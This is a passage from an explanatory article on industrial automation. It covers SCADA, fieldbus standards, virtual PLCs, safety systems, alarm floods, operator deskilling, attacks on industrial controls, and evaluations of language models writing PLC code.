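This is fast enough for a water tank, whose level hardly changes in 7 seconds, but far too slow to stop a conveyor, so fast control has to stay at the site. A belt moving at 1 meter per second would carry a box 7 meters in 7 seconds, compared with 35 mm in the earlier PLC example. Even the flow loop in a water pipe, which needs a calculation every second, would get a new measurement only every 7 seconds.

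Making the line 12 times faster, at 115,200 bits per second, cuts the time for the messages to 3 ms, but the 100 ms delay remains, so the round still lasts more than 5 seconds. Dividing the sites among five radio channels shortens the round to about 1.4 seconds because the server can poll all five at once, but the owner has to pay for five channels.

Polling also slows down when sites stop answering. The specification suggests that the server wait at least a second for a reply at this line speed. If a storm cuts off ten of the 50 sites and the server tries each one twice, those ten take 20 seconds, and the round grows from 7 seconds to about 26. The operators then wait longer for new readings from the other 40 sites, at a time when they most need them. Engineers can reduce the delay by having the server try the silent sites less often.

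A Modbus device on such a line transmits only when it receives a request, so an alarm at site 12 may have to wait for the site's next turn. Some other SCADA protocols let a site report an urgent event immediately, and can have an RTU send only the values that have changed, which shortens the messages. Fifty sites with ten registers each produce about 6 million readings a day, so many historians save a reading only if it differs from the last one by a set amount.

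### From isolated minicomputers to web browsers

Early SCADA systems ran on minicomputers, such as DEC's PDP-11, and had no connection to other systems. Each maker used its own protocol, so owners had to buy new RTUs from the same maker. Some owners kept a second computer connected to every site in case the first failed.

Local area networks later allowed owners to divide the work among several computers. One might poll the sites, another run the operators' screens and a third store historical data. If one failed, the others could keep running. Standard network protocols extended this arrangement over longer distances, so a regional center could supervise several local ones, and the company's offices could read production data. In the early 2000s, suppliers began to offer screens that operators could open in a web browser, without special software on each computer.

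Owners rarely replaced everything at once. A modern server may still poll 30-year-old RTUs over a slow radio channel, using message formats designed for the communication lines of the 1970s. The new connections also ended the isolation that had protected the older systems from intruders.

On a pipeline or a power grid, SCADA is the only practical way to see the whole system, and engineers have to plan around slow links and long drives to broken equipment. In a factory, the term often refers to a software package on an ordinary PC, connected by a fast network to PLCs in the same building. The software shows the state of the machines, logs faults and counts parts. If it fails, the machines can usually keep running, and somebody can walk over to check them. Many small production lines have no central server.

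### From field device to production schedule

Engineers commonly describe a plant's equipment and software as a series of levels. The time scales below are approximate:

| Level | What it contains | Example in a chemical plant | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A flow transmitter and a valve | Continuous |
| 1 | Controllers and their I/O | Calculating how far to open the valve | Milliseconds to seconds |
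| 2 | Supervisory computers and HMIs | An operator changing the flow setpoint | Seconds to minutes |
| 3 | Production control | Tracking batches and the day's output | Minutes to shifts |
| 4 | Production scheduling | Choosing which products to make next week | Days to months |

Orders pass down through the levels. For example, if the schedule calls for 20 tons of a product, production control assigns the order to a tank, the supervisory computer loads the recipe, and the controllers hold the temperatures and flows it requires. Meters then measure how much the plant made and send the figure back up.

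Thomesse's *Fieldbus technology in industrial automation* (2005) explains that such models at first described only functions. Engineers later used them as plans for the networks themselves, with a separate network between each pair of levels. The boundaries between levels vary by version. Control's *ExxonMobil, Honeywell bond over enterprise-level interoperability*, for instance, puts production management software at Level 4 and above, along with business planning.

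### The fieldbus disputes

By the end of the 1970s, each of the main PLC makers had its own network, so connecting two brands required a converter. General Motors started a project to define a common network for its factories, the Manufacturing Automation Protocol (MAP), and Boeing began a similar project for offices. GM chose a method in which devices take turns holding a "token" and may transmit only while they hold it, which sets a known limit on how long each device has to wait. Boeing chose Ethernet, in which two devices could transmit at the same time, corrupt each other's messages and have to resend them. Ethernet therefore couldn't guarantee when a message would arrive, but this was acceptable for office documents.

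MAP was meant to connect controllers and machines, but most sensors and actuators still had their own pairs of wires. In a plant with 1,000 of these devices, an electrician had to install, label and test 1,000 pairs. A fieldbus is a digital network that connects many of these devices to a controller over a shared cable. It can carry other data besides measurements, such as a warning that a transmitter needs cleaning. With some fieldbuses, the electronics in a valve can perform the PID calculation, which distributes control further than the first DCSs did.

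According to Thomesse, engineers had said by 1971 that they needed simpler wiring, and in 1981 Brown Boveri and the French electricity company EDF tried a digital fieldbus at a solar power plant in the south of France. National projects followed: FIP in France in 1982, P-Net in Denmark in 1983 and PROFIBUS in Germany in 1984. In 1985 the IEC set out to choose a single world standard. At the end of 1986 its committee expected to finish by June 1989.

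The committee published the part on cables and electrical signals in 1993 but couldn't agree on how devices should take turns to transmit. Experts wrote a compromise, which a minority of members blocked at the end of the 1990s. The IEC's leadership then issued an ultimatum, and the committee settled the matter by putting the rival systems into one standard, IEC 61158. Thomesse counts eight incompatible families in it. Felser and Sauter (2002), in *The fieldbus war*, count 18 systems, probably because they include the variants within each family.

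There were technical reasons for having more than one fieldbus. A chemical plant can tolerate a slow network, but it needs one that can power its transmitters without igniting flammable gas. A packaging machine needs much faster messages. But the committee had planned a slow version and a fast one for these different needs. Thomesse found that the basic needs were very similar across industries, and that competitors pushed for requirements that matched their own products.

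Commercial interest therefore explains most of the failure. The preface to a book on industrial networks from the German publisher VDE Verlag also concludes that no party was willing to withdraw support for its own product. Automation World's *Fieldbus Wars, Ten Years Later* adds that some companies developed a fieldbus because they thought a competitor's fieldbus was giving it an unfair advantage. Customers had wanted to buy any controller and plug it in, but they still had to check which fieldbus each device supported.

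Many plants avoided the choice by keeping their 4–20 mA wiring. In 1985 Rosemount began developing HART, which adds a digital signal to the same pair of wires. The controller can still read the current, while a technician uses the digital signal to check or adjust the transmitter.

### Ethernet, Windows and OPC

Ethernet eventually replaced many of these networks, although GM had passed over it for MAP. Ethernet equipment was cheap because offices bought so much of it, and its timing improved. Modern Ethernet gives each device its own cable to a switch, which prevents collisions, though messages may still wait in a queue. Makers of control equipment added their own methods for sending urgent messages on time.

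Those methods differed, so the makers repeated the fieldbus dispute over Ethernet. Felser and Sauter had warned in 2002 that this might happen. A companion to the fieldbus standard soon had nine Ethernet proposals, and the VDE Verlag preface lists seven variants as the best known. IEC (2019) added network types 25 and 26 to the main standard. As a result, two devices with identical Ethernet sockets may be unable to exchange data.

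Modbus spread more easily because it was simple and anyone could use it without paying a license fee. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification* (2004) describes the same requests and replies on serial lines and on Ethernet, with gateways connecting the two. An owner can therefore connect an old RTU to a new network without reprogramming the RTU. But Modbus identifies data only by number, so an engineer who wants to read another company's flow meter has to check its manual for which register holds the flow and in what units.

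During the 1990s, suppliers moved their operator screens and SCADA software from special-purpose computers to PCs running Microsoft Windows. The PCs were cheaper, but each software package still needed a separate communication program, called a driver, for each kind of controller. Five SCADA packages and 20 kinds of controller could require 100 drivers. In 1996 a group of automation companies published a common interface called OPC, originally short for "OLE for Process Control." OLE was a Microsoft method for sharing data between Windows programs. With OPC, each kind of controller needed one server program and each SCADA package needed one client program, so the same combination required 25 programs.

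The first version of OPC required Windows. Its successor, OPC Unified Architecture (OPC UA), works on other operating systems and can run inside a controller. It can also describe the data, so a program receives a temperature in degrees and not just the contents of register 7. This works only if suppliers describe their equipment in the same way. According to the OPC Foundation's *Driving the Future of Industry* (2026), making data useful is still the industry's biggest challenge. The foundation promotes its own standard as part of the answer, but the history of Modbus and the fieldbus supports its point that a connection alone isn't enough.

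### Why PLC, DCS and SCADA functions overlap

Shared networks and cheaper processors have made PLCs, SCADA systems and DCSs more alike. PLCs now perform PID control, and DCS controllers handle the start and stop logic that International Paper once left to relays. Since about 1998, most large PLC makers have also sold SCADA software to go with their controllers. A plant can connect several PLCs to central screens and get something close to a DCS.

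NIST describes PLCs as local controllers in both DCS and SCADA systems, and says that real installations may combine the two kinds of system. In the electricity industry, a DCS runs the power station while a SCADA system supervises the grid, and the two exchange data to match output to demand. A 2022 Business Wire announcement described ExxonMobil's plan to replace both the DCS and the PLCs at one plant with a single system.

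The names are still useful because they indicate what engineers designed a system to do well: responding to a machine in milliseconds, configuring hundreds of loops with one set of tools, or handling sites that may be out of contact for hours.

### Virtual PLCs at Audi

Until recently, almost every PLC was a separate piece of hardware. A virtual PLC is a program that does the same job on a shared server. It runs the same scan cycle but reads inputs and sets outputs through a network.

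Audi wanted virtual PLCs because its factories had accumulated so many devices. According to Siemens, which supplied the software, delivery times for new hardware were growing, and technicians had to install many updates by hand. According to Audi's *Edge Cloud 4 Production*, the company first used the servers for assembly work and planned to move the PLCs later. Audi chose its small Böllinger Höfe plant for the first trials because each car spends longer at each station there, giving staff more time to deal with problems.

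The preparation took about three years. An office server can pause one program for a few milliseconds to run another without users noticing, but a pause in a PLC program delays every output. Broadcom supplied software to run the virtual machines and handle their messages in real time, and Cisco supplied the network. In March 2025 Audi announced that virtual PLCs were controlling production of a Lamborghini body at Böllinger Höfe.

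These controllers also performed safety functions, which had previously required special hardware. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Siemens and Audi are taking the shop floor to the next level* (2025) reports that TÜV, a German inspection organization, had certified the Siemens product as fail-safe. A fail-safe controller puts the machine into a safe state when it detects a fault in itself or its connections.

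By January 2026, virtual PLCs were running in Audi's A5 and A6 body shop at Neckarsulm, which makes several hundred bodies a day. The system connects about 100 robots. Audi says they work together "with millisecond precision," though this doesn't specify the system's maximum response time. Audi also says its move to central servers has eliminated more than 1,000 industrial PCs, but these displayed instructions to assembly workers and were not PLCs.

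Shared servers bring back the single point of failure of the 1960s control computers, because a broken server could stop every cell whose program it runs. A second server can take over, but both still depend on the network. The robots, sensors, motors and I/O remain beside the line because software on a server can't replace them.

### Open process automation at Baton Rouge

ExxonMobil has instead used open standards to move control to general-purpose hardware. In 2016 it asked the industry for such standards, which led to the Open Process Automation Standard (O-PAS). O-PAS covers the connections between controllers, I/O and software. The first commercial plant to run on O-PAS finishes adhesive resins in Baton Rouge, Louisiana.

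Control's *Plug-and-play punches in* reports that ExxonMobil completely removed the plant's old DCS and began making product with the new system on November 18, 2024. The new system handles about 100 control loops and 1,000 I/O points. Dave DeBari, who led the technical team, said a technician could unpack a new controller and have it communicating with the I/O in less than 20 minutes. He said the same job takes hours to a day with a PLC and days to a week with a DCS.

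The new controllers are industrial PCs. In Control's *Inside ExxonMobil’s live rollout of open process automation* (2026), Toriano Jackson, the engineer who maintains them, said they cost about $1,800 each, while a DCS controller could cost $10,000. The plant has more than 30 controllers, so if each PC replaced one DCS controller, the saving would be about $250,000. That excludes integrating the parts and training the staff, which are likely to cost more with an open system.

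Accounts of the system's first year and a half are mostly positive. Jenkins's *First open process automation (OPA) control system at a commercial manufacturing facility* says that DeBari reported stable operation with no issues in February 2025. Jackson later described two problems. Routine maintenance on a Windows virtual machine caused an operator to briefly lose control of the console, and the first major upgrade caused interruptions because the team hadn't tested the software for long enough. Neither he nor DeBari is a neutral source, and Yokogawa, which integrated the system, sponsored the coverage of Jackson's talk. But Jackson had little reason to invent the problems, and he said the system had since gone months without needing his attention. It kept running on batteries when the area lost power for about six hours.

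Other companies are at an earlier stage. In the refining magazine PTQ (2026), Vien Nguyen, a Yokogawa engineer who helps write the standard, reports that Shell and Reliance operate test systems and that Petronas uses one with 200 I/O points to train technicians. Nguyen says that O-PAS "is not for everybody," because some plants won't save money with it. Yokogawa also has a commercial interest here, since it will continue to sell its CENTUM DCS.

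ExxonMobil's next O-PAS project was a PLC upgrade at another site in Baton Rouge, but it still planned to move its older Honeywell systems to Honeywell's own replacement platform. At the resin plant, ordinary industrial PCs now do the calculations, but dedicated I/O modules still read the transmitters and move the valves.

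## How automated plants fail

An industrial PC can run a control loop as well as a purpose-built controller, but either one will act on a false reading, and neither can move a jammed valve. Engineers try to design plants so that such faults do little harm. Operators have to deal with the rest, and they may face too many alarms at once or be out of practice. Controllers also need protection from intruders.

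### Equipment and program faults

In a fail-safe design, a part that loses its power or signal moves to the position that does the least harm. For example, air pressure holds a steam valve open against a spring, and if the air supply fails, the spring closes the valve. A cooling-water valve usually works the opposite way and opens when the air fails. A Stop button wired so that a broken wire stops the motor follows the same principle. Sometimes neither position is safe. Closing a vessel's outlet protects the equipment downstream, but the vessel may overfill.

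Fail-safe parts don't help when a sensor reports a believable but wrong value. Suppose a steam-heated tank has a setpoint of 80 degrees and its transmitter sticks at 76. The controller calculates a constant error of 4 degrees, so the integral part of the PID rule keeps opening the steam valve further. The tank overheats while the operator's screen still shows 76.

A working control loop can also hide a fault elsewhere. If a tank develops a slow leak, the level controller lets in more water, and the level looks normal until the inlet valve is fully open. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control could "camouflage" failures until they were beyond control. She recommended that the control system also monitor for unusual movements, such as a valve opening much further than usual, and that automatic systems "should fail obviously."

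For the most dangerous faults, plants install a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, controller and valves and shuts down part of the process independently of normal control. On the heated tank, a safety controller might close a separate steam valve when a second temperature sensor reads 95 degrees. If the safety system shared the first transmitter, it would also receive a reading of 76, so the fault that caused the overheating would prevent the shutdown. A separate program similarly protects against programming errors. But if engineers choose 95 degrees because they wrongly believe the contents are stable up to 100, the tank can still explode even when both systems work as designed.

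A safety system may do nothing for years, so a broken part can go unnoticed until the plant needs it. Engineers therefore estimate the chance that it will fail on demand. If a part's dangerous failures are rare and show up only in tests, the average chance is approximately:

Chance of failure on demand = failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

The division by 2 is there because a part that fails at a random time stays broken, on average, for half the interval before a test reveals it. Suppose the safety valve sticks open once in 50 years, the sensor fails dangerously once in 100 years and the safety controller once in 500. With yearly tests, the total is:

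0.010 + 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.016, or about 1 in 60

International standards divide these chances into four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The example reaches level 1. Testing every six months halves the total to 0.008, which is level 2. If the tank overheats once every five years, the safety system would fail to stop it about once in 310 years with yearly tests and once in 625 years with tests every six months. These figures cover only random equipment failures, not mistakes such as a technician bypassing the sensor for maintenance and forgetting to reconnect it.

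False alarms matter too, because an unnecessary shutdown loses production and the restart carries its own risks. Many plants therefore use three sensors and shut down when any two readings pass the limit, so a single stuck sensor can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one. In the example, however, the valve accounts for most of the risk, so a second valve on the same steam pipe would reduce the risk more than extra sensors would. That benefit depends on the two valves failing independently, and dirt in the pipe could jam both.

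### Milford Haven and alarm floods

On the morning of July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, and lightning started a fire in one unit. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, running. A valve meant to let liquid out of one of the unit's columns, a debutanizer, was shut, but the control system showed it as open.

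Liquid kept entering the column, and relief valves sent the excess toward the flare, where the refinery burned unwanted gas. The liquid overfilled the drum meant to catch it on the way, and a corroded pipe beyond the drum broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded roughly five hours after the first disturbance. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously, and repairs cost about £48 million.

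According to the official investigation, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each operator had needed only 30 seconds to understand and act on an alarm, the two could have handled 44 between them. The rest would have pushed the important ones off the screen.

Alarms were only one of the causes. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the British safety regulator's summary, also lists poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The control room's graphics gave no overview of the process. An overview might have shown that more liquid was entering the column than leaving it, even though the valve display was wrong.

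Distributed control systems (DCSs) made alarm floods more likely. On an old instrument panel, each alarm needed its own lamp and wiring, so engineers had a reason to install fewer. In a DCS, an engineer could add an alarm by typing in a limit, and a single fault could set off dozens. If a pump stops, for example, the flow falls, one tank runs low and another fills up, and each of these changes may set off several alarms. Bainbridge had warned 11 years before Milford Haven that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators.

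IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, concluded that every alarm should have a documented response and that there should be no more alarms than an operator can monitor. A British industry guide in 1999 and an American standard in 2009 turned such advice into regular practice. Engineers review each of a plant's alarms, ask what the operator should do about it, and delete those that require no action. They reserve the highest priority for a small share of the rest. They can also set the system to suppress alarms that follow from a known event, such as a low-flow alarm after an operator deliberately stops a pump.

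A common target is no more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. Research reported in the trade magazine Control Design suggests that this is very conservative, because alarms didn't really start to queue up until there were 30 in 10 minutes. Dave Strobhar, who founded the industry research group behind the work, said that 20 to 25 might be manageable with better operators and displays. Companies that struggle to meet the target have an interest in a looser one. At Milford Haven, the operators received about 250 alarms in 10 minutes, far more than even the looser target would allow.

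### Bainbridge's argument about skill

Even if operators understand what has gone wrong, they may no longer be good at correcting it by hand. Bainbridge traced this problem to the way engineers divide the work. Engineers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can. They leave the operator the tasks they can't yet automate, and give little thought to whether one person can do them all. In practice, those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

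Operators lose the skill needed to take over if they don't practice it. An experienced operator changing a flow by hand needs only a few adjustments before it settles at its new value. An operator who is out of practice overcorrects, so the flow swings above and below the target. The operator then has difficulty telling whether the original fault or the corrections caused the swings. Because operators take over mainly when something is wrong, Bainbridge argued that they need to be more skilled and less busy than average at those times.

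Operators need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act before building up that knowledge.

Monitoring is no easier, since experiments on attention had shown that even highly motivated people couldn't keep watching a display on which very little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, so a person can't check every one.

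Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, which the next generation would lack. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. Phister had called for regular training in 1959 for the same reason.

Her remedies depended on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response also has to be automatic, and if engineers can't make it reliable, they shouldn't build a process whose failure would be unacceptable. For slower failures, she suggested that operators run the process by hand briefly in every shift. She evidently expected some managers to laugh at this, because she immediately offered simulators as the alternative. Simulators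 can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

### Later evidence on skill loss

The most direct test in process control was an experiment by James Henry at Lamar University in Texas, which Strobhar discusses in the Chemical Processing interview *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). Henry spent about three weeks training engineering students to run a debutanizer, the kind of column involved at Milford Haven, on a distributed control system. The students then let advanced process control, software that makes many of an operator's routine adjustments, run the column for different lengths of time.

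After one week the students had lost about 10 percent of their skill. After two weeks their accuracy had fallen from about 60 percent to about 30 percent, and it stayed there no matter how much longer the software ran. Strobhar's group commissioned the study. People with three weeks' training may also forget faster than those with 20 years' experience, and Strobhar expects real operators to show the same pattern but not the same numbers. If he is right, turning the software off for one week every few months, as some companies have done, is poorly timed as well as expensive, because most of the loss occurs within two weeks. He suggested that turning it off for an hour in a shift might work better, which is essentially what Bainbridge had proposed 40 years earlier, but no data yet supported it.

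In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize their earlier analysis of 18 studies comparing how people perform with more and less automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Few of the studies used real operators in realistic settings.

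Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews' awareness improved, and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues objected that the failure in the experiment was a valve that wouldn't close, while the automation, a computerized guide to operating procedures, kept working. They also argued that the measure of awareness recorded whether crews knew which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference. The first objection is the strongest, because crews with a working assistant should handle a stuck valve well, so their success is little evidence of what happens when the assistant fails. But Wickens and colleagues don't show that the lumberjack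 effect occurs in real control rooms either, and they call that an open question.

Studies of airline pilots help to separate manual skills from cognitive ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and removed parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognizing failed instruments. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 percent with both the autopilot and its guidance display off.

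*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 pilots on a manual landing approach and found that precise control fades. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Both results fit Bainbridge's argument, but they suggest that the larger danger is the loss of skill in diagnosis and planning. This is a problem for control rooms, where moving a valve takes a few keystrokes and the hard part is deciding which one to move.

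The evidence from medicine is less clear. After doctors at several centers began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, according to HMP Global Learning Network. But the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this extra work might explain the decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a later study, describes that study's results as reassuring.

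Refresher training can be simple. Even watching a video can help people recall a skill, though less experienced employees benefit more from practical exercises, according to a review of research on high-risk industries described by Ruhr University Bochum (2022). Airlines and shipping companies have well-established refresher courses. The chemical industry has no comparable standard, according to *What should I do now?*, which reports promising results from two small trials, one with 24 trainee technicians in virtual reality.

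### Why old protocols trusted every command

Manual skill is also a defense against intruders. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and utility workers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand.

Many controllers can't distinguish an intruder's command from an operator's. Nothing in a Modbus request, for example, proves who sent it, and its error check detects only accidental changes, such as those from electrical noise. This design was reasonable in 1979, when processors and memory were scarce, the line connected a few devices owned by one company, and anyone who could reach the wires could probably also reach the equipment's switches. The fence around the site protected the controllers, but it was no longer enough once companies connected their plants to office networks and the internet.

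Newer protocols can verify the sender, but only if the devices at both ends support this, and a 30-year-old remote terminal unit usually doesn't. Verification could also lock operators out during an emergency if a digital certificate has expired. Plants therefore put much of the protection around the old equipment. For instance, a firewall between the office and control networks can limit which computers may send commands. NIST recommends several layers of defense, including physical, network, hardware and software security, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the others.

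### Stuxnet and the attack on a Saudi safety system

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was the first publicly known malicious software designed to damage industrial equipment. It altered the programs of Siemens PLCs at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, making centrifuges spin at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service around that time. Journalists and researchers widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged responsibility. Analysts disagree about how long it delayed the enrichment program.

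Stuxnet infected a plant whose control network had no direct connection to the internet, so isolation alone was not enough. It also showed that operators can't rely on a controller to reveal tampering. A plant can guard against this by using sensors that bypass the controller, such as a vibration sensor with its own display, and by regularly comparing each PLC's program with a trusted copy.

In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, could have prevented the system from shutting down a dangerous process. The safety controllers had a fail-safe design, which stops the process when a controller can't confirm its own condition. This worked as intended when the controllers detected an inconsistency and shut down part of the plant, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. The attackers probably triggered the shutdown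 by mistake. Nobody was hurt.

The earlier safety calculation assumes that failures are random and independent, and the attack weakened that assumption. An intruder can disable the safety system first and then disturb the process. Plants can reduce this risk by keeping the safety system on its own network and using a physical key switch that blocks program changes. Mechanical relief valves also help because they open under pressure and have no software.

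### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing about 500 liters of water a second for four hours before anyone noticed. The extra flow was too small to cause a flood. That December, attackers struck about 30 wind and solar sites in Poland and damaged some of their control equipment. The sites lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, because each could run without instructions from a control center.

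On August 19, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies warned of a campaign against Siemens S7 controllers, the family that includes the S7-1500. They called it "an active threat" and said that AI was helping the attackers develop their tools (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). They warned that poorly protected controllers could lead to equipment damage or safety incidents, but they described reconnaissance and preparation and did not confirm any damage. The attackers were looking for controllers exposed to the internet, so an owner's most useful first step is to make sure that none are.

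The FBI issued a broader warning on December 5, 2026. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that campaigns using AI had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The warning was mainly about breaking into computer systems and stealing data, so it isn't evidence that AI-assisted attackers had taken control of machinery. But an intruder in a company's office network may be able to reach its controllers if the firewall between them is poorly configured.

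*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organizations to contain such attacks automatically. In an office, this can mean disconnecting a suspect computer within seconds. In a control room, the suspect computer might be the operators' only view of a running process, and a false alarm could force a shutdown. A plant can more safely automate disconnecting its control network from its office network, provided its engineers have checked that the process can run without the office network.

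## Generative AI in control engineering

The attackers in the 2026 warnings used AI to develop their tools, and control engineers have begun to use it to write programs. The engineers mostly use large language models, generative AI systems that produce text and code. Suppliers also offer AI that advises operators, and a few want AI to choose what the equipment does next.

| Use | What enters the model | What comes out | Who or what checks it |
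|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and explaining control code | A written requirement, the I/O list, existing programs | A program, or an explanation of one | A compiler, tests and an engineer |
| Advising operators and maintenance staff | Alarms, past readings, manuals | A likely cause or a suggested action | The person who receives the advice |
| Choosing control actions | Live measurements and a goal | A setpoint or a movement | Fixed limits in the controller and a separate safety system |

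The time available to check a model's output depends on the task. An engineer can review a program for an hour before loading it, while an operator responding to an alarm may have a few minutes. If a model corrects a flow every second, nobody can approve each correction, so other software has to enforce the limits.

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a programming assistant with four levels of access. It can discuss a program, write code, compile it and load it into the PLC, but the engineer has to request each step. The researchers tried it on a small plant that sorts metal discs by color. They gave the model the plant's I/O list, signal names and existing programs, but also had to explain where the discs were stored and which way the belt ran, because a list of signals doesn't show a plant's layout. The demonstration worked, but they have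 not yet measured how much the plant information helps.

The engineer Dan Malyszko describes a similar arrangement for operators in *Designing Workflows that Link the PLC, Unified Namespaces and AI* (Automation World, 2025). The model monitors the plant's data. If a reading seems unusual, the model looks up what the signal means and where else the plant uses it, then suggests an action. An operator has to approve the suggestion before anything reaches the PLC.

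### From a written specification to function blocks

Owners of process plants usually describe in prose how they want the plant controlled. A specification might allow acid to flow into a reactor only while the level is between 20 and 90 percent. An engineer then has to find the right function blocks and connect them. According to *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), this can take ten engineers more than a year for a mid-sized plant.

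They work with the DCS supplier ABB and built a system that does the job with OpenAI's GPT-5. The model reads one section of the specification at a time, selects the blocks and a control strategy, such as a cascade, then adds the connections and alarm limits. Ordinary software draws the diagram. On 65 sections from ten specifications, the model always chose the right strategy and made 98.6 percent of the strategy's connections correctly. It got 168 of 173 alarm settings right, but omitted or invented the others.

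The researchers estimate that this saves 94 to 96 percent of an engineer's time, but they exclude the time for checking that the diagram does what the customer wants. By their estimates, drawing a section by hand takes 86 to 128 minutes, correcting the model's version takes 5, and carefully reviewing either version takes about 43. With the review included, the total falls from 128–171 minutes to 48, still a large saving of 63 to 72 percent. The model costs only 63 cents a section.

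Real projects may be harder than the test. A language model generated the test specifications and people reviewed them beforehand, whereas customers' documents can be inconsistent or incomplete. The researchers also excluded much of the logic between the main blocks from the score because engineers can write it in many valid ways. When they tried the system on commercial projects, including a desalination plant, they had to interview experienced engineers about how to use ABB's blocks.

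### Programs that compile but don't work

A compiler checks that a program follows the rules of its language, not that it controls the machine correctly. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 tasks in structured text, ran each resulting program beside a correct one and compared their outputs after every scan. On average, 85 percent of the programs compiled but only 75 percent produced the right outputs throughout.

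Many of the errors involved the order of operations within a scan. In one task, four stored bits had to shift by one place. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote a program that copied the new value into the first bit before moving the old values, so the new value spread to all four bits, which went from 1111 to 0000 instead of 0111. A later reset hid the mistake, and the program finished the test with the correct outputs. Comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 failures the researchers examined in detail, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34.

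The models passed 87 percent of tasks whose correct program had 20 lines or fewer, but only 49 percent of tasks whose correct program had more than 80.

Even correct-looking commands can fail if the program doesn't confirm their effect. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, connected generated programs to simulated machines. One program closed a gripper, waited a fixed time and then raised a lift:

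Lift = Grip AND Timer done

When the gripper was slow, though still within its specified range, the lift rose without the part. The program needed a signal from the gripper instead of a timer:

Lift = Grip AND Part held

A program may also have to fit into an existing project, where it must use the right signal names and blocks. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, tested this on 65 sections of industrial plants. All three groups tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026:

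| What the program had to do | Tested by | GPT-5.5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile | Chen and colleagues | 97% of tasks |
| Give correct outputs in every scan | Chen and colleagues | 84% of tasks |
| Complete one basic function on a simulated machine | Kim and colleagues | 84% of runs |
| Coordinate several functions in one job | Kim and colleagues | 84% of runs |
| Coordinate separate jobs that share equipment | Kim and colleagues | 25% of runs |
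| Compile inside an existing project | Tu and colleagues | 100% of tasks |
| Give correct outputs inside an existing project | Tu and colleagues | Average score of 65 out of 100 |

Shared equipment was difficult for every model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed about 97 percent of the runs with one basic function but only about 14 percent of those with shared equipment. GPT-5.5's programs also broke a safety rule in 65 percent of the runs in which they had to coordinate the movements of shared equipment.

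These rates understate what current AI can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since the tests, and progress has been fast. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed only 9 percent of the basic runs and none with shared equipment. Kim and colleagues also gave each model a single attempt and didn't let it run the program and correct it, as an engineer normally would. The last two rows of the table come from a system that let the model test and repair its work.

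Every model Chen and colleagues tested produced code that compiled more often than it worked, so this gap is likely to persist even as scores change. An engineer can infer little from a 97 percent compilation rate about whether an assistant's code will run the machine.

### Checking AI's code with more software

Formal verification can cover far more situations than a test on the machine. The engineer states a property, such as "whenever StopOK is 0, Motor is 0," and a program called a model checker uses mathematics to look for any sequence of inputs that would violate it, without trying every combination one by one.

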